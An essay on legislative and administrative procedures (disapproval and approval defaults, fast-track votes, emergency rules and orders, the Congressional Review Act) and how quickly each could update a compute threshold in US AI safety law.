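The US Sentencing Commission has worked under a disapproval default since 1987. Congress created it in 1984 to write guidelines for federal criminal sentences, because judges were punishing similar offenders very differently. The commission can raise or lower penalties. It publishes its priorities in June, proposes amendments in January, takes public comments and usually votes in April. It must send the amendments to Congress by May 1. Congress then has 180 days to change or reject them, and any it leaves alone take effect on November 1.

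The U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed more than 800 amendments between 1987 and 2024, and Congress rejected two of them (Sidhu and Wilhelm 2025, *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*).

Both rejections came in 1995. A 1986 law set the same minimum sentence for dealing a given amount of crack as for dealing 100 times as much powder cocaine, and the guidelines followed that ratio. The commissioners agreed unanimously to abandon it and voted 4 to 3 to treat the two drugs equally. They also proposed lower penalties for money laundering. Congress rejected both changes and let the other 25 amendments in the package take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2023) notes that no fast track covers such rejections. But President Clinton signed the bill six weeks after it was introduced, two days before the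 amendments were due to take effect.

Clinton could have saved the amendments if he had vetoed the bill and a third of one chamber had backed him. But he opposed them too, writing in his *Statement on Signing Legislation Rejecting U.S. Sentencing Commission Recommendations* (1995) that the commission would have reduced crack penalties "dramatically". So the only two rejections happened when the president and Congress agreed, which is when a disapproval default protects a proposal least.

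In 2007 the commission made a more modest cut to crack penalties. Congress let it take effect, as a former vice chair of the commission recounts on FindLaw. Few members would have wanted to vote for lighter drug sentences, and none had to. A disapproval default could likewise help an AI commission relax a pointless rule soon after an accident.

The low rejection rate doesn't show that Congress agreed with the other amendments. Members may not have noticed many of them, and commissioners can drop ideas that they expect Congress to reject. The Congressional Research Service suggests consulting Congress early for this reason. The default also doesn't help if nobody can make a proposal. From 2019 to 2022 the commission had too few confirmed members to vote, so it sent Congress no amendments.

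The 2008 bank rescue law used a disapproval default for a single, urgent decision. It let the Treasury hold up to $250 billion of troubled assets at any one time, or $350 billion if the president certified the need. To raise the limit to $700 billion, the president had to send Congress a plan, and the higher limit took effect after 15 calendar days unless Congress enacted a resolution against it.

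Under the timetable Davis describes, congressional leaders had to recall Congress by the second day if it was away, and members had to introduce the resolution by the third. The House committee could hold it for only five days, and in the Senate it didn't go to committee. Either chamber could take it up by the sixth day, with two hours of debate in the House and ten in the Senate. Days the resolution spent awaiting the president's decision didn't count towards the 15, so the president couldn't defeat it by waiting. An AI law with a short objection period would need the same clause.

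President Bush asked for the rest of the Troubled Asset Relief Program money in January 2009. The Senate defeated a resolution to disapprove the request by 52 votes to 42. A week later the House voted 270 to 155 to disapprove, but its vote had no legal effect. If releasing the money had required approval from both chambers, a House vote like that would have stopped it.

### Changes that need the legislature's approval

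Agency rules normally take effect unless Congress disapproves them under the Congressional Review Act. Many Republicans want the opposite default for the most expensive rules. Under the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a rule with an annual financial impact of $100 million or more could take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*. Congress would have 70 legislative days to approve a rule, according to the AFL-CIO, a union federation that opposes the bill.

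The House passed the bill in 2023 by 221 votes to 210. Its supporters have little chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, and they failed to add it to a large budget law that needed only a majority, according to E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss*.

States have gone further. Ballotpedia (2025) counted 22 bills of this kind in 17 states in the first half of 2025. Legislators in Kansas and North Carolina passed theirs over the governors' vetoes. South Dakota passed one in March 2026, with a threshold of $3 million in costs over two years. In Oklahoma, any rule that legislators have not expressly approved now counts as rejected, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Major Administrative Rules Reforms Take Effect in Oklahoma*.

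Many of the state laws apply the test to a rule's cost, so they mostly make it harder to tighten rules. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2023), which campaigns for such laws, presents it as an advantage that Florida's governor can deregulate without the legislature while agencies need legislative approval for costly new rules. The group also reports that Florida agencies have proposed fewer new rules each year since the law passed in 2010. That suggests that requiring approval discourages agencies from proposing rules, though the count doesn't show whether the missing rules were good ones.

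Under a test like Florida's, lowering an AI compute threshold would probably need a vote because it puts costs on developers, but raising it would not. Under the federal bill's wording, a large relaxation could also need a vote, since it could have a financial impact of $100 million.

### How Britain's Parliament uses both defaults

British ministers make many detailed rules through statutory instruments, and the act that gives them the power also determines what happens if Parliament does nothing. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House annuls it, normally within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, it has no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament approves it, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The negative procedure is a legislative veto of the kind that *Chadha*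 forbids in the United States.

Parliament hardly ever uses its power to annul negative instruments. In the two sessions from 1994 to 1996, a joint committee considered 2,399 of them. The two Houses debated 18 motions to annul or revoke them and passed none, according to Hansard (1996), the official record. In the 2016–17 session, ministers laid 537 negative instruments and members formally objected to 21, according to the House of Commons' *Sessional Returns*. The Commons last annulled one in 1979 and the Lords in 2000, according to the Institute for Government.

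Rejections are rare under the affirmative procedure too. In 2002, officials searching the Lords' records found only two, of an order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and one on London election expenses in 2000 (Hansard, 2002). In February 2026 the Lords voted 295 to 62 against blocking regulations under the Public Order Act, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

The default changes British outcomes so little because the government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its time. The affirmative procedure mainly guarantees a decision in Parliament. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes two disputed negative instruments, one on trade with Northern Ireland and one blocking a Scottish law on gender recognition. The deadline for annulling them passed before the Commons had debated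 either. The default has much more effect in the United States, where presidents often face a Congress that the other party controls.

A British variant, the "made affirmative" instrument, is more useful for AI. It becomes law as soon as the minister signs it, but lapses unless Parliament approves it by a deadline. Ministers use it sparingly. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counts seven in a session that had 270 instruments made under the negative procedure. Similarly, the US War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Such a deadline is consistent with *Chadha* because the original statute ends the power, so Congress doesn't have to cancel it.

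### How much Congress may hand over

An approval default raises few constitutional problems, because Congress makes each change itself. A disapproval default lets somebody else make binding rules, so it has to satisfy the non-delegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate.

The doctrine is lenient, requiring only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the people using the power. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the Sentencing Commission eight to one, calling its work an "intricate, labor-intensive task" well suited to experts. The Court has used the doctrine to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a commentary on the most recent major case.

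*Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had told the regulator to keep redefining which services the fund covers as technology advances, and challengers said this gave the regulator unlimited power. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It said that a statute must make clear the general policy and the limits of an agency's authority, and that this one did, since the regulator could fund only essential, widely used and affordable services.

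An AI law would probably pass this test if it told an official to set the threshold that best covers models presenting a defined catastrophic risk. A law that let the official choose any threshold "in the public interest" would be less likely to pass, particularly as three justices wanted a stricter approach.

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of producers only proposed prices, and a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A panel of AI developers or private auditors could therefore recommend a threshold, but a government body should have real power to change it before it takes effect.

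*Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) sets a further limit. The Supreme Court struck down a 1996 law that let the president sign a spending or tax bill and then cancel individual items in it, because this in effect let him amend statutes by himself. A clause letting a commission "amend section 3" of an AI law by default might fail for the same reason. Drafters can avoid the problem by letting an agency set the threshold by regulation, so that a later change carries out the statute instead of amending it. For example, the statute could set the threshold at "10^26 operations, or another figure that the Secretary sets by rule under the following criteria".

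Bullock's advice to state important powers explicitly applies here. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers act. Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review, thinks the decision left the doctrine "more tenuous", while Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers its future far from settled. Stating that the official may both raise and lower the threshold would remove much of the doubt.

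### Which default suits which change

The best argument for letting a rule take effect unless Congress disapproves it is that Congress is busy and often divided, and an AI rule can go out of date while it waits for approval. Members who object can still force a vote. The best argument for requiring Congress to approve a rule first is accountability. If a rule takes effect because Congress did nothing, nobody knows whether Congress agreed, failed to notice, or lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, and companies may have to obey a rule that most members opposed.

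How much weight to give each argument depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose a proposal is right with probability *p*. Failing to adopt a right proposal does harm *M*, and adopting a wrong one does harm *L*. Letting the proposal take effect if Congress does nothing is the better default when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *M*).

Suppose wrongly leaving a dangerous model uncovered is nine times as bad as wrongly regulating a harmless one. A proposal to tighten the rules should then take effect by default if it has more than a 10 percent chance of being right, and a proposal to relax them only if it has more than a 90 percent chance. If a commission is right 70 percent of the time, its tightening proposals should take effect unless the legislature disapproves them, and its relaxing proposals should take effect only if the legislature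 approves them. Somebody who thinks overregulation is nine times as bad would choose the reverse, which is roughly Florida's rule. Somebody who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would let both kinds of proposal take effect unless the legislature disapproves them. The calculation can't settle which defaults to use, because people disagree about which mistake is worse and by how much.

Making rules easier to tighten than to relax also makes mistaken tightening hard to reverse. If the commission lowered the threshold to 10^25 by mistake, raising it back would count as relaxing and would need both chambers and the president, so under divided government the mistake could last for years. This weakens the argument supporters can make for easier tightening, that a needless audit wastes money while a catastrophe can't be undone.

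An expiry date would help. A cut could take effect at once but lapse after 12 months unless Congress approved it in a fast-track vote, much like a made affirmative instrument. But if Congress failed to approve a justified cut, the law would return to the old figure, which would by then be a year further out of date.

Having different defaults for tightening and relaxing the rules also requires a legal test for what counts as tightening. Lowering the compute threshold clearly counts, because every model the law already covered stays covered. Replacing the threshold with a test of capabilities would both bring in capable models trained with little compute and release mediocre ones trained with a lot. The safest definition would treat any change that releases a model as relaxing, but then the switch to a capability test, one of the most useful reforms, would have to take the slower route.

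Politics may rule out different defaults for tightening and relaxing the rules. Trump could veto a law that made tightening easier, and a Democratic Congress would have little reason to pass one that made relaxing easier. The two sides might accept the same default in both directions if the stakes were small enough. Changes that kept the threshold within a range such as 10^25 to 10^27 could take effect unless Congress disapproved them, while changes outside that range would need its approval. To keep Trump's Commerce Department from using this power only to raise the threshold, the law could require a mixed commission to recommend a figure by a fixed date each year, and the department to adopt that figure or publish its evidence for a different one.

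## Timing one rule change through each route

Whichever default the law uses, a change can still come too late. Suppose an AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On day 0, the federal testing centre confirms that a model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations can find and exploit software flaws without help. Legislators had expected this ability only above the threshold. The centre wants to lower the threshold to 10^25.

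Suppose also that the centre needs 14 days to write up its evidence, that Congress is in session, and that a new threshold applies as soon as it becomes law. The 14 days is a guess, but nearly every route starts with it, so a wrong guess would shift those totals by about the same amount.

### Through Congress

An ordinary bill can pass quickly when the leaders of both parties want it. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11, 2001, attacks. The law forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok took 50 days from introduction to signature in 2024, although its sponsors had spent months drafting it in private. At that speed, the lower threshold would become law on day 64.

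AI bills have moved more slowly. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft was out by June 4. That day, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a campaign group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Seven weeks later the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Subramanyam pressed for a committee markup in September, according to Kelley. That month Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and again override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December 4, 183 days after the Roll Call report, Trahan had rewritten the House bill and neither chamber had passed it.

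Drafting takes little of the time, even for those bills, which would set up a whole system of regulation. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, and had a full discussion draft about two weeks later. A one-line amendment would be much easier to write, but it would still need committee approval, floor time and 60 Senate votes, and other members would try to attach their own provisions to it.

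Under a fast track with 30 days for committees and 30 for the floor, like the one in the Senate tariff bill S. 5081, Congress would finish by day 74. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution, so the process would end by day 86. If Congress allowed itself only 15 days, as in the 2008 bank rescue law, the process would end by day 41. A proposal that arrived in late July could take about five weeks longer because of the August recess.

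These are upper limits, so Congress could finish sooner. An ordinary bill that everyone supports might even pass in less time than the 86-day fast track. The fast track is useful when a committee chair or 41 senators want to delay the vote.

Using a commission would add the time its review takes. In the quickest base-closure review, in 1991, the commission reported 80 days after the Pentagon sent its list. The 2005 review took about four months. The new threshold would take effect by day 121 with the 1991 review time and the 15-day vote, or by day 206 with the 2005 review time and the 60-day vote. Both figures assume that the commission already has its members.

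### Through ordinary rulemaking

If the law let an agency lower the threshold, the change could in theory take effect by day 104. That allows 14 days to write the proposal, 30 for public comments, 30 to answer them, and the usual 30 before a final rule takes effect. White House review can add up to 90 days for the proposed rule and another 90 for the final one, which would move the effective date to day 284.

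Important rules usually take much longer. GAO examined 16 of them in 2009 and found they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. Agencies spend much of this time building a record that will survive a lawsuit. Changing one number would probably take less time than these averages, because GAO chose substantial rules. But a number that decides which companies face audits would also attract lawsuits.

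In June, Amodei complained that policy, and especially legislation, "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Judging by GAO's figures, handing the decision to an agency might make it even slower. The July FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules, including licensing rules for a new kind of auditor, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That would be very fast by federal standards, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

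### Through a rule that takes effect first

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can also waive the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. GAO reported in 2012 that between 2003 and 2010, agencies published about 35 percent of major rules without first proposing them. In GAO's sample, agencies asked for comments on 77 such rules but never followed up on 26 of them, so an interim rule can become permanent without anyone answering the objections to it.

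The Commerce Department has controlled exports of AI chips largely through interim final rules. It released its first big set on October 7, 2022. Some restrictions applied that day and the rest within two weeks. The department took comments until the end of January 2023 and issued revised rules in October 2023. It didn't need to show good cause, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A domestic safety rule would have no such exemption unless the AI law included one, in which case the lower threshold could apply on day 14.

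Drug law offers a more cautious model. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily ban a new drug if it finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It must give 30 days' notice, so changing an AI threshold through the same steps would take until day 44. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for one more while the agency works on a permanent ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in 1991. Even the short notice can change the outcome. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would ban kratom, a plant that some people use for pain, and withdrew the plan six weeks later after a public outcry.

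A similar clause in an AI law could let an official lower the threshold for one year, with 30 days' notice, if there is evidence of a named dangerous ability. Because the clause would state the power explicitly and limit how long it lasts, it would probably survive a challenge better than a general claim of good cause.

### Through an order against one model

An emergency order stops a particular company from developing, using or releasing a particular model, but it doesn't change the threshold. In June, Amodei called for AI regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with required technical testing. That agency also has emergency powers. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, and let it fly again 20 months later.

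The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed emergency order process for AI. If a licensed auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and the order binds the company as soon as officials serve it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can mean ten years in prison.

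A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The order expires seven days after the decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, while the provisional one is still in force. If the company waits until day 10 to ask and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order.

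If the Secretary hasn't ruled on the hearing by day 45, the provisional order expires, no final order can follow, and the bill forbids another provisional order on the same facts. A company whose model posed a real danger would then be free of the order because officials had missed a deadline. A better clause would extend the provisional order by a few days and require a daily explanation to Congress.

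A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each renewal. The bill sets no limit on renewals. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but a company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court decides otherwise.

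None of this would help with the model in the example, which is too small to count as a frontier model under the July bill. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit too applies only to frontier models. Officials facing a dangerous smaller model would probably use export controls, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, and its developer would not get the hearing and deadlines that the bill gives developers of frontier models. An emergency power should therefore depend on what a model can do, with no minimum amount of compute.

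The draft SAFE AI Act would make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Officials need some of that time to write standards and hire evaluators. But to hold back one model for all 18 months, using orders as long as those in the FRONTIER Act, they would need a provisional order, a final order and five renewals.

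The licences in Schiff's MONITOR Act would reduce the need for emergency orders, because a model would stay unreleased while the regulator deliberated. This would protect the public even if the regulator were slow, but would also delay harmless models. The Act would still need a way to catch models that fall outside its definition.

### The totals

| Route | Fast case | Slow case | Source of the figures |
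|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Day 64 | No law after 183 days | TikTok law of 2024; Roll Call and Hashim and colleagues on the FRONTIER Act |
| Fast-track vote | Day 41 | Day 86 | Davis on the 2008 bank rescue law; PolicyRisk on S. 5081 |
| Commission, then a vote | Day 121 | Day 206 | Base-closure rounds of 1991 and 2005, with the voting times above |
| Ordinary rulemaking | Day 104 | About four years | Administrative Procedure Act; GAO's 2009 study |
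| Emergency rule | Day 14 | Day 44 | Chip export rules of 2022; drug scheduling law |
| Emergency order against one model | Day 0 | A few days, if the company gets notice | FRONTIER Act, U.S. House of Representatives |

The fast-track and commission figures assume that neither chamber cancels the vote and that the president signs.

The compute needed for the dangerous ability keeps falling while lawmakers work. If it falls sixfold a year, developers could match the model in the example with 1.3 × 10^25 operations by day 86, and a threshold of 10^25 would still cover them. By day 141 they would need only 10^25, so a threshold that took effect later would already be too high. The slow commission route misses that date by two months. An average rulemaking misses it by more than three years, by which time the ability would take roughly 1/1,300 of the original compute. If the compute needed fell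 only threefold a year, the deadline would be about day 230.

Whoever proposes the figure should therefore choose one that will be right when the rule is expected to take effect, with some margin for delay. For the slow commission route, that would mean proposing about 7 × 10^24 instead of 10^25. Members might object to a threshold lower than today's evidence requires, so the proposal would need to include the arithmetic.

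### When an emergency measure lapses or loses in court

A rule that an agency issues first and explains later may not last. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued an emergency standard requiring large employers to make workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The Supreme Court blocked it 69 days later, holding that OSHA had probably exceeded its powers, and the agency withdrew it. A lower court had noted that OSHA had issued only ten emergency standards in fifty years, and that only one of the six that were challenged had survived.

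Another of OSHA's emergency standards, for health care workers, expired without a court striking it down. It took effect in June 2021, and the law called for a permanent version within six months. That December, OSHA said it couldn't finish in time and withdrew most of the standard, although infections were rising again.

Congress can extend a temporary measure before it expires, but it may put off deciding whether to make it permanent. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned all drugs closely related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban when it was about to expire in 2020, extended it several more times, and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the original order. The repeated deadlines led Congress to keep the ban in force, and members could cite them to justify their votes, but they didn't make Congress settle the matter quickly.

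If an emergency cut to a compute threshold lapsed, the old threshold would return and the newly covered developers would immediately no longer have to comply. A company could publish its model's weights the next day, and no later order could get them back. A court that sent an emergency rule back to the regulator for a better explanation could leave the rule in force in the meantime, as courts sometimes do, but nobody has that option when a rule reaches its expiry date.

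### Raising the threshold instead

Now suppose the centre finds that models trained with 10^26 operations pose no serious risk and wants to raise the threshold to 10^27. The three routes through Congress have the same deadlines as before, though after an accident members might take all the time allowed.

Ordinary rulemaking is faster for the increase because the Administrative Procedure Act waives the 30-day wait for a rule that relieves a restriction. The agency could finish by day 74 instead of day 104. The July FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay would push the increase to day 254 at the earliest, and the act wouldn't let officials use this route for a cut.

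Emergency rulemaking is harder to justify when the change would remove unnecessary reports, because having to file them seldom puts a company in danger. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to let truck makers sell engines that exceeded a pollution limit if they paid a penalty. Only one company, Navistar, needed the rule. A competitor sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down because rescuing one manufacturer from its own business decision did not qualify as an emergency.

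Officials can relax a rule without formally changing it by choosing not to enforce it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule whose export controls included the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Courts rarely review a decision not to enforce, so relaxing a rule in practice can take a day. Officials can't tighten a rule this way, because they can't enforce a threshold that isn't yet law.

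Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act are also easier to loosen than to reimpose. A company can ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

### Two treaties that skip ratification

International agreements are usually slower to change than domestic law, because each government has to ratify every change. Two agreements have procedures that avoid this delay, and a future AI agreement would probably use one of these procedures.

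The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adding a chemical takes an amendment that governments must ratify, but the parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They circulate the proposal six months before a meeting and try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. The process takes about a year in total. The parties used it in 1990 to turn a planned 50 percent cut in some chemicals into a complete phase-out.

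The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses "tacit acceptance" for most technical rules in its main safety treaty. Governments circulate an amendment for six months and adopt it by a two-thirds vote. It then counts as accepted after a set period of at least a year, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later, so the whole process takes at least two years. Under the previous treaty, governments had to accept each amendment expressly, and none adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force.

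Both treaties limit the quick procedure to technical details and count silence as consent, much like a disapproval default. Even so, their fastest changes take four to eight times as long as an 86-day fast track. If the compute needed for an ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall sixfold during a Montreal adjustment and 36-fold during a maritime amendment. An AI treaty that fixed a compute threshold would need a formula for lowering it each year, or a body that could act between meetings.

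### How quickly the models change

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. At Google's pace, a laboratory would release about seven models during an 86-day fast track. But many releases are cheaper or smaller versions of existing models, and few of those would justify changing a threshold.

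The spring of 2026 gives a better test. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On June 9, at most 69 days later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. An 86-day fast track that began with the preview would have ended after the public release, while the 41-day version would probably have ended before it. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, faster than any vote could have.

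AI development may be speeding up. Anthropic was building its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). One concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same faster. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

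Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If so, even a fast vote lasts for a large part of one company's lead over another.

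Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a decisive level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days, slightly less time than one fast-track vote takes. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, enough for Congress to vote several times.

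The length of the wait also determines whether Congress can respond to a particular model. A 14-day wait would end on the day the testing centre sent its proposal. A 60-day wait would be long enough for the 41-day fast track, and a 90-day wait would be only just long enough for the 86-day one. A law that combined a waiting period with a fast track should coordinate their lengths so that the wait doesn't end before the vote.

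### Where a vote is fast enough

A fast-track vote is quick enough for foreseeable changes, such as a yearly correction for better algorithms, a new rule for counting compute, an extra category of reportable incident, and nearly any relaxation of the rules. If one of these takes three months, somebody files unnecessary reports or a few models go unaudited for a while. An ordinary bill is too unpredictable even for these changes, and a commission suits them only if it meets every year and proposes figures with a margin.

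A vote is too slow when a company is about to sell a dangerous model or publish its weights, or when a model is already helping to train its successor. In these cases an official has to act within days, and Congress can only confirm or end the measure afterward. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't give Congress either role. The Secretary must send the committees a copy of each order within three days, but Congress doesn't have to vote on the order, however many times the Secretary renews it.

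Under the bill, a provisional order and a final one together last up to 135 days, which would leave Congress time to vote. If the final order started a 60-day fast track around day 45, Congress would finish by day 105 and the president by day 117. The law could forbid any renewal without Congress's approval. The president would usually sign the resolution, since the order came from the president's own Commerce Secretary, so supporters would need only a majority in each chamber. Opponents would only need to defeat the resolution, because the order would expire by itself. If the order did not expire, ending it would take a new law, and probably a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

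Congress would still have no quick remedy if a Secretary refused to issue an order. It could pass the order as a joint resolution, but a president who agreed with the Secretary could veto the resolution.

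## The Congressional Review Act: a fast vote that can only remove rules

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress quickly cancel a new agency rule by passing a joint resolution that senators can't filibuster. Congress can't use the Act to write a rule, amend one or order an agency to make one, and it has no quick way to force an agency to act. By December 3, 2026, Congress had used the Act to remove 43 rules, 39 of them under President Trump. The Act covers nearly all federal agencies, so it would apply to most AI safety rules even if the AI law didn't mention it.

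### From submission to removal

An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect. A "major" rule, such as one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, must then wait at least 60 days. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, explains that the meaning of "rule" is broad here and includes guidance and policy documents. The term excludes an agency's internal management and decisions about particular parties, such as an order to one company.

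Once an agency submits a rule, members have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. A legislative day starts when a chamber formally opens a sitting and ends when it adjourns, so recesses don't count and the window can last many months. The Act fixes the resolution's wording, with blanks for the agency and the rule, so members can't amend it or use it to cancel only part of a rule.

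If a Senate committee has not acted on the resolution after 20 calendar days, 30 senators can petition to bring it to the floor. Debate there lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority passes the resolution. The Senate can use these shortcuts only until its window closes. The House has no special procedure because its majority can already schedule a vote at any time. Once the president signs the resolution, the rule has no force, and the law treats it as though it had never taken effect.

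A rule that arrives with fewer than 60 legislative days left in a session gets a second window for a fast vote, because it counts as newly submitted on the 15th legislative day of the next session. This "lookback" matters most after a presidential election, when a new Congress can use it on the outgoing administration's last rules. In 2024 it reached back to August 16, about five months before President Biden left office. Agencies can't know the cutoff date in advance because it depends on when Congress adjourns, according to *After Midnight*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

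The agency also may not reissue a removed rule in "substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same. This ban has no end date and applies unless Congress specifically authorises the rule in a later law.

### Forty-three rules in thirty years

Congress removed only one rule in the Act's first 20 years, an OSHA standard to prevent injuries from repetitive and awkward work. OSHA issued the standard in November 2000, and a Republican Congress and President George W. Bush removed it in March 2001. OSHA has never issued another general standard on the subject.

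| President | Rules removed | When | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | March 2001 | 0 |
| Obama | 0 | – | 5 |
| Trump, first term | 16 | 14 in the first four months, the rest by May 2018 | 1 |
| Biden | 3 | June 2021 | 11 |
| Trump, second term | 23 | 22 in 2025, one in April 2026 | None by December 2025 |

The figures up to December 2025 come from Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. None of the 17 vetoed resolutions became law.

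Agencies publish roughly 3,000 to 4,000 final rules a year, so Congress could have used the Act on something like 100,000 rules since 1996. It has removed about one in 2,000. Rules issued late in a president's term have been removed more often. In January 2025, more than 1,000 rules fell within the lookback period, about 100 of them with an expected annual impact of $200 million or more, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025). Congress removed 13 of these rules by the usual route, or about 1 percent.

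That share is low partly because the Biden administration had planned for the lookback. It finished its most important rules, such as those on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, early in 2024. The White House office that reviews rules also judged which later ones Congress was likely to remove. In The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, Jack Jones and Richard Revesz count more than 100 major rules issued during the lookback without a court-ordered deadline, of which Congress removed two. Revesz ran the White House office, so he is assessing his own work, but his account is supported by the list of removed rules, which includes one that restricted motor vehicles in a single recreation area.

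Nearly all the removals follow a change of party in the White House because a president will rarely sign away a rule from their own administration, according to American Action Forum, a centre-right research group. Removing a rule therefore usually requires a new president whose party also controls both chambers. All but one of the 43 removed actions dated from the previous administration. The exception came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose director in 2017 was still an Obama appointee. But Democrats removed nothing after taking over the White House in 2009 with majorities in both chambers.

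Under divided government, presidents mostly veto the resolutions, as Biden did in 2023 and 2024. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that the Act may take on a different role when Democrats take control of Congress in January. They could pass resolutions against Trump's rules, but he could veto them. A vetoed resolution still puts members and the president on record. Balla, Dooling and Perez therefore study which resolutions members introduce, cosponsor and vote on, as well as the few that succeed.

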